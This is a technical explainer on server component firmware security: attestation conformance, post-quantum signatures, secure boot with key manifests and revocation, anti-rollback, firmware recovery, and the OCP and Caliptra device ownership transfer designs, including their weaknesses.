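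NVIDIA describes attestation in several of its network products, including the ConnectX-8, as based on SPDM and "OCP guidelines". Those products use SPDM 1.1, which is below the profile's minimum version. NVIDIA's December 2025 list of supported commands also lacks the four that the profile takes from SPDM 1.2 (NVIDIA, 2025). According to NVIDIA's documentation, then, these products follow OCP's general approach but don't meet version 1.1 of OCP's profile.

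NVIDIA's AI accelerators can attest too. Intel describes a remote NVIDIA service that compares a GPU's evidence with stored reference values. In April 2025, according to an IETF wiki page, the ConnectX-7 network card was the only NVIDIA product with reference values in the CoRIM format, so an operator couldn't use CoRIM to check both NVIDIA's GPUs and its network cards at that time.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

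The Open Compute Project (OCP) profile for Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs) requires ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a device's private key from its public key and forge the device's evidence. OCP plans a separate profile for ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard designed to resist such attacks, once the IETF finishes the standard for using it in these tokens. The new profile will have its own identifier but keep the same claims, so verifier makers should be able to reuse the software that compares them.

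The whole certificate chain has to change along with the token's signature algorithm. If the certificates still use ECDSA, an attacker who can break ECDSA could forge a certificate for their own ML-DSA key and sign false evidence with it. The chain includes the maker's certificate for the device identity key, which is difficult to replace after the device leaves the factory.

Signature size is another obstacle. An ECDSA P-384 signature takes up 96 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, takes up 4,627. In pull request 89, Damato proposed mandatory algorithms for "quantum readiness", then said that some devices or regions might not be able to implement ML-DSA-87. Damato suggested leaving the choice of algorithms to the EAT profile, which so far defines only ECDSA.

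## How does a component reject unauthorised firmware, and how can a new owner take control?

A component rejects unauthorised firmware by checking its signature with a key that software can't change. Kelly describes how this works in a device whose root of trust is its read-only code. Before delivery, the maker burns the hash of a public key into the device's fuses, which are bits that the device can set but never clear. At every start, the device then does the following:

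1. The read-only code copies the public key and the first changeable program from flash memory into memory inside the chip.
2. It hashes the copied key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
3. If they match, it uses the key to verify the signature on the copied program.
4. If the signature is valid, it starts the program, which can then check the next one.

The public key can stay in ordinary flash because replacing it changes its hash, so the device rejects an attacker's key. Storing the hash instead of the key also saves fuses, since the hash takes up 48 bytes and the shortest RSA key that Kelly allows takes up 384. The device copies everything into the chip's memory before checking it, so it runs the same program that it checked. No external interface may access that memory during the check.

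### Key manifests

In this simple version, the private key that matches the fuses has to sign every firmware release. Kelly recommends adding a **key manifest**, a signed list of other public keys. The read-only code verifies the manifest with the fused root key, then verifies the firmware with a key from the manifest.

The root private key then signs only manifests, which change less often than firmware. Its holder can keep it in a secure module with no network connection, while the systems that build firmware use the everyday signing keys. If a thief copies an everyday key, the holder of the root key can sign a new manifest that omits the stolen key. But the old manifest still has a valid signature, so the thief could reinstall it with malware signed with the stolen key. The device therefore needs a way to refuse old manifests.

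### Revoking keys and blocking old firmware

In Kelly's example, each manifest has a number. When the device receives a valid manifest that calls for revocation and whose number is one higher than the number recorded in the fuses, the read-only code burns the next fuse. From then on, the device rejects the older manifest. One byte of fuses is enough to revoke eight keys or manifests. Because the number can rise only one step at a time, a card that missed several manifests while stored in a warehouse may have to install them in order.

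Kelly recommends that the device activate a new key before it revokes the old one. The operator must also update the backup and recovery firmware, or the device may reject its backup when it next needs to use it. The device must always keep one valid key, so the last key cannot be revoked.

If a firmware bug let an attacker burn a new key and revoke the current one, the attacker could take ownership of the device. Kelly therefore requires the device to start from a signed image that contains the revocation instruction.

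To block old firmware signed with a key that hasn't been revoked, the device uses the security version number (SVN), which rises with security fixes. For example, a card that has recorded 5 as its minimum refuses firmware with SVN 4. Kelly requires every device to have some form of protection against old firmware and to store it separately from key revocations. This protection usually needs more storage than the revocations do, because each part of the firmware that updates independently may need its own minimum.

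### What happens after a failed check

Kelly requires that a failed firmware check neither permanently disable the device nor cause it to run unverified code. Otherwise, a power cut during an update could leave the device unusable, or an attacker could deliberately corrupt the firmware and then supply malware as the replacement. The device therefore keeps trying its permitted sources, such as a second flash image or a USB connection, and verifies any firmware it finds.

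OCP's *Secure Firmware Recovery* specification describes how another part of the server can supply replacement firmware. The latest final version appears to be 1.0, while CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow*, updated in May 2026, follows the fifth release candidate for version 1.1. The device sets a status value to show that it needs an image. A controller, such as the server's management controller, identifies the device, sends the image in pieces and tells the device to activate it. The device verifies the image cryptographically, then either boots it or reports an error. According to *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025), this process usually delivers only the initial firmware, which then accepts the rest through an ordinary update. The initial image has to be small because the management bus is slow. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) estimates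 that sending 200 KB takes about four seconds.

### IBM's model of ownership

Secure boot gives control of a device to whoever holds the root private key, which at delivery is usually the maker. A buyer who wants to decide which firmware runs has to take over that control. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018), in *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*, an IBM white paper, set out a way to do this. They define the owner as the party that controls which firmware may run, which need not be the party that bought the device or has it in its building. The device keeps four records:

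- The **current owner**, whose key authorises changes.
- The **previous owner**.
- The **designated successor**, if the current owner has named one. The device refuses a transfer to anyone else.
- **Reversibility**, which determines whether the previous owner can take the device back.

Suppose a cloud company sells a server to a bank. The company signs a command that names the bank as the next owner. If the transfer is reversible, the company can cancel it, for example if the bank hasn't paid. Once the bank has accepted ownership and erased the company's record, the company can't reclaim the server. A thief who intercepts the server can't claim it, because the device accepts only the named next owner. The records need less than 6 KB of storage.

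However, the seller must know the buyer's key, and a company that sells old servers through a broker may not know who the buyer will be. Palmer and colleagues suggest handing the device over to a shared service key instead, but anyone with that key, including the seller, can then take ownership.

### Why the newer design uses a neutral state

OCP's later *Device Ownership Transfer* specification, by Hillier and Zhang, removes the direct handover. They argue that authenticated transfers are too hard to manage at the scale of the largest cloud companies, especially when those companies install new devices or retire old ones. Instead, the old owner returns the device to a neutral state, and the new owner claims it from there. In that state, the device uses the vendor's keys to check firmware, so its condition is known whoever owned it before. The seller and buyer don't need each other's keys,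 and the vendor has no part in an ordinary sale.

The CHIPS Alliance blog post *Device Ownership Transfer* explains why owners shouldn't burn their own keys into the fuses. The next owner couldn't remove the old key without expensive help from the manufacturer, so companies might scrap servers that still work.

The specification gives the owner two key pairs. The device stores only the public halves:

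- The **code authentication key** (CAK) determines which firmware may run. The device uses it to verify the owner's signature.
- The **locking authorization key** (LAK) determines who may change or remove the code authentication key.

The owner's signature is an additional requirement. If the device also requires the vendor's signature, firmware needs both, and Kelly's rules don't allow either to override the other.

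Separate keys could also let an owner lend control of a device to a tenant. The tenant would hold the private CAK and approve firmware, while the owner would keep the private LAK and could take the device back. OCP is still discussing this use. Hillier and Zhang would require the vendor to sign the firmware that handles ownership commands, presumably because a tenant could otherwise install a version that ignores the owner's commands.

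### The four states

| State | Owner's keys in the device | Firmware the device accepts | How the device leaves this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | None | Firmware that passes the vendor's check, if there is one | Someone installs a CAK or a LAK |
| Volatile | CAK, in temporary memory | Firmware that the owner has also signed | A power cycle erases the CAK, or someone locks the device |
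| Locked | CAK and LAK, in permanent storage | Firmware that the owner has also signed | The owner unlocks it with the private LAK |
| Disabled | LAK only | Firmware that passes the vendor's check | The owner unlocks it with the private LAK |

The volatile state suits an operator whose platform root of trust can reinstall the key after every power cycle and whose verifier can confirm that it did. The locked state suits owners who need to keep control after a loss of power. The disabled state suits an owner who accepts the vendor's firmware but wants to stop anyone else from installing a key. Hillier and Zhang advise against the disabled state unless the vendor signs all the firmware and settings.

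The specification is inconsistent about how a device leaves the disabled state. Its state diagram uses the command DOT_ENABLE, but this command isn't defined in the command list, where DOT_UNLOCK does this instead.

### One card from purchase to resale

Suppose a cloud company buys a network card, uses it for several years and sells it:

1. The card arrives uninitialized. The company sends DOT_INSTALL with its CAK and the lowest SVN it will accept. The card enters the volatile state.
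2. The company sends DOT_LOCK with the same CAK, its LAK and a signature by the private LAK. The card checks all three and enters the locked state.
3. A year later, the company changes its firmware-signing key. It signs the new CAK with the private LAK and sends both in DOT_ROTATE. The card replaces the old CAK and stays locked.
4. Before the sale, the company sends DOT_UNLOCK_CHALLENGE, and the card returns a random value.
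5. The company signs this value offline with the private LAK and returns the signature in DOT_UNLOCK. The card verifies it, erases the LAK and moves the CAK to temporary memory. It is now in the volatile state.
6. The company turns the power off and on. The card loses the CAK and becomes uninitialized.
7. The buyer sends DOT_INSTALL with its own CAK.

The signature in step 2 shows that the company holds the matching private key. Without that check, the company could accidentally lock the card to a key it can't use.

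The card's minimum SVN also returns to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes, because Hillier and Zhang want each owner to be able to set its own policy. The buyer therefore doesn't inherit the seller's protection against old firmware and should set a suitable minimum in step 7. An owner's minimum can't be stored only in burned fuses, because the card couldn't lower it at the next transfer.

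### Trusting the first party to install a key

DOT_INSTALL doesn't require a signature, so an uninitialised card accepts the first CAK anyone sends it. This is called **trust on first use**. Hillier and Zhang chose it so that the vendor wouldn't have to authorise the first owner and no owner would have to authorise the next.

An attacker who intercepts the card during shipping could install and lock their own keys before the buyer does. The buyer then couldn't install firmware or perhaps even start the card. The attacker could also leave malicious firmware on it. If the card requires the vendor's signature too, the attacker can't run arbitrary code, but could still install an old vendor release with a known security hole.

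After delivery, a compromised management controller could send the same commands. If the card is in the volatile state, the controller has another chance to install a key after every power cycle. It could also lock the card with the attacker's LAK, because DOT_LOCK requires a signature by the new LAK but no proof that the sender holds the private CAK.

Hillier and Zhang address this with attestation and recovery. They recommend that a device's evidence include its ownership state, hashes of the owner's keys and the keys that authenticated its current firmware. A verifier could then reject a card that contains a stranger's key. Because this is only a recommendation, a buyer can't assume every device reports these details. DOT_GET_INFO returns the state and the hashes, but its listed output has no signature, so a compromised controller could forge the reply.

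Attestation can reveal an attacker's lock, but the buyer, who doesn't have the attacker's private LAK, would need the vendor's help to remove it. Hillier and Zhang point out that any device with fuses its owner can program faces a similar threat. This comparison is a reasonable defence of their design, since nobody could reverse an attacker's change to the fuses. Palmer advises installing the owner's key as early as possible in the device's life, which leaves an attacker less time.

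### Why the unlock challenge should change

An owner that locks or disables a device chooses the challenge the device will later issue: a random value, an identifier unique to that device or a fixed value. The specification lets owners weigh security against convenience. A fixed challenge is presumably easier to manage because the owner can sign it in advance.

If the challenge never changes, an attacker can reuse a recorded signature. Suppose an owner unlocks a card for repair, then locks it again with the same LAK and challenge. An attacker who recorded the first signature could send it again and unlock the card. If the owner used the same challenge for all its cards, that signature would unlock every card with that LAK. An identifier unique to each device would limit the attack to one card. With a fresh random value, the old signature wouldn't work.

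DOT_ROTATE seems to have a similar weakness, because its signature covers only the new CAK. Suppose an owner rotates to key B, discovers that someone has stolen it and rotates to key C. An attacker could then resend the first rotation command and restore key B. Caliptra's version should prevent this. According to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*, the device applies a rotation only if it has burned fewer fuses than the command specifies, and each rotation burns two.

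### The vendor's override

Kelly forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock, backdoor or recovery keys. Kelly also wants the customer's keys to replace the manufacturer's completely or, in devices that check two signatures, to take priority over them. Hillier and Zhang, however, give the vendor a key that can return a locked or disabled device to the uninitialized state. The vendor uses this key with the DOT_OVERRIDE command, for which the device always issues a random challenge.

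The override is intended only for returns and repairs. If an owner loses its private LAK or makes a mistake that prevents it from unlocking the device, the vendor needs the override to repair the device for reuse. This is a good practical reason, but the two documents still conflict, because Kelly prohibits keys that can remove the owner's lock without the owner's consent. Restricting the override to returns and repairs also depends on the vendor's conduct, because the command requires only the vendor's signature. A thief who had the vendor's private key and could send commands to a device could replace the owner's keys.

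In Hillier and Zhang's partial remedy, a vendor may let the owner turn off the override when it installs the LAK, but doesn't have to. An owner who wants to follow Kelly's rule therefore has to buy a device with this option and accept that losing the key may make the device useless. An attacker who claims a device first could also turn off the override, and then even the vendor couldn't use it to free the device.

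### Does the new owner need authorisation?

Palmer's attestation document also conflicts with the newer design. Once a device has an owner's update key, which authorises changes to its critical configuration, Palmer allows that key to be changed only through an "authenticated ownership transfer". Hillier and Zhang's design removes authentication between successive owners, which they list as an advantage.

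They reply that the current owner authorises returning the device to the neutral state, not transferring it to a particular buyer. For a locked device, this meets part of Palmer's requirement, because only the vendor can remove the owner's keys without the private LAK, but the next owner's claim is still unauthenticated. The reply doesn't work for a volatile device, because anyone who can interrupt its power can remove the owner's key. Palmer's update key and the CAK may also have different uses in a particular device, so a maker could perhaps satisfy both documents by protecting the update key separately, though the specifications don't explain how.

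### Implementation in Caliptra

The Caliptra project is building the newer design. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a technical guide with the same title as the blog post, describes the same four states and adds one for a device whose ownership record is missing or damaged. Caliptra keeps the owner's keys in ordinary flash and authenticates them with a secret key that depends on the number of burned fuses. Each lock or unlock burns another fuse, so a copy of an old record no longer works. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 fuse bits, enough to lock and unlock a device 32 times.

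According to the technical guide, the reference code doesn't yet hash the vendor's override key in the documented format. A maker that followed that format could therefore program a hash that the current code wouldn't match, and the override would fail.
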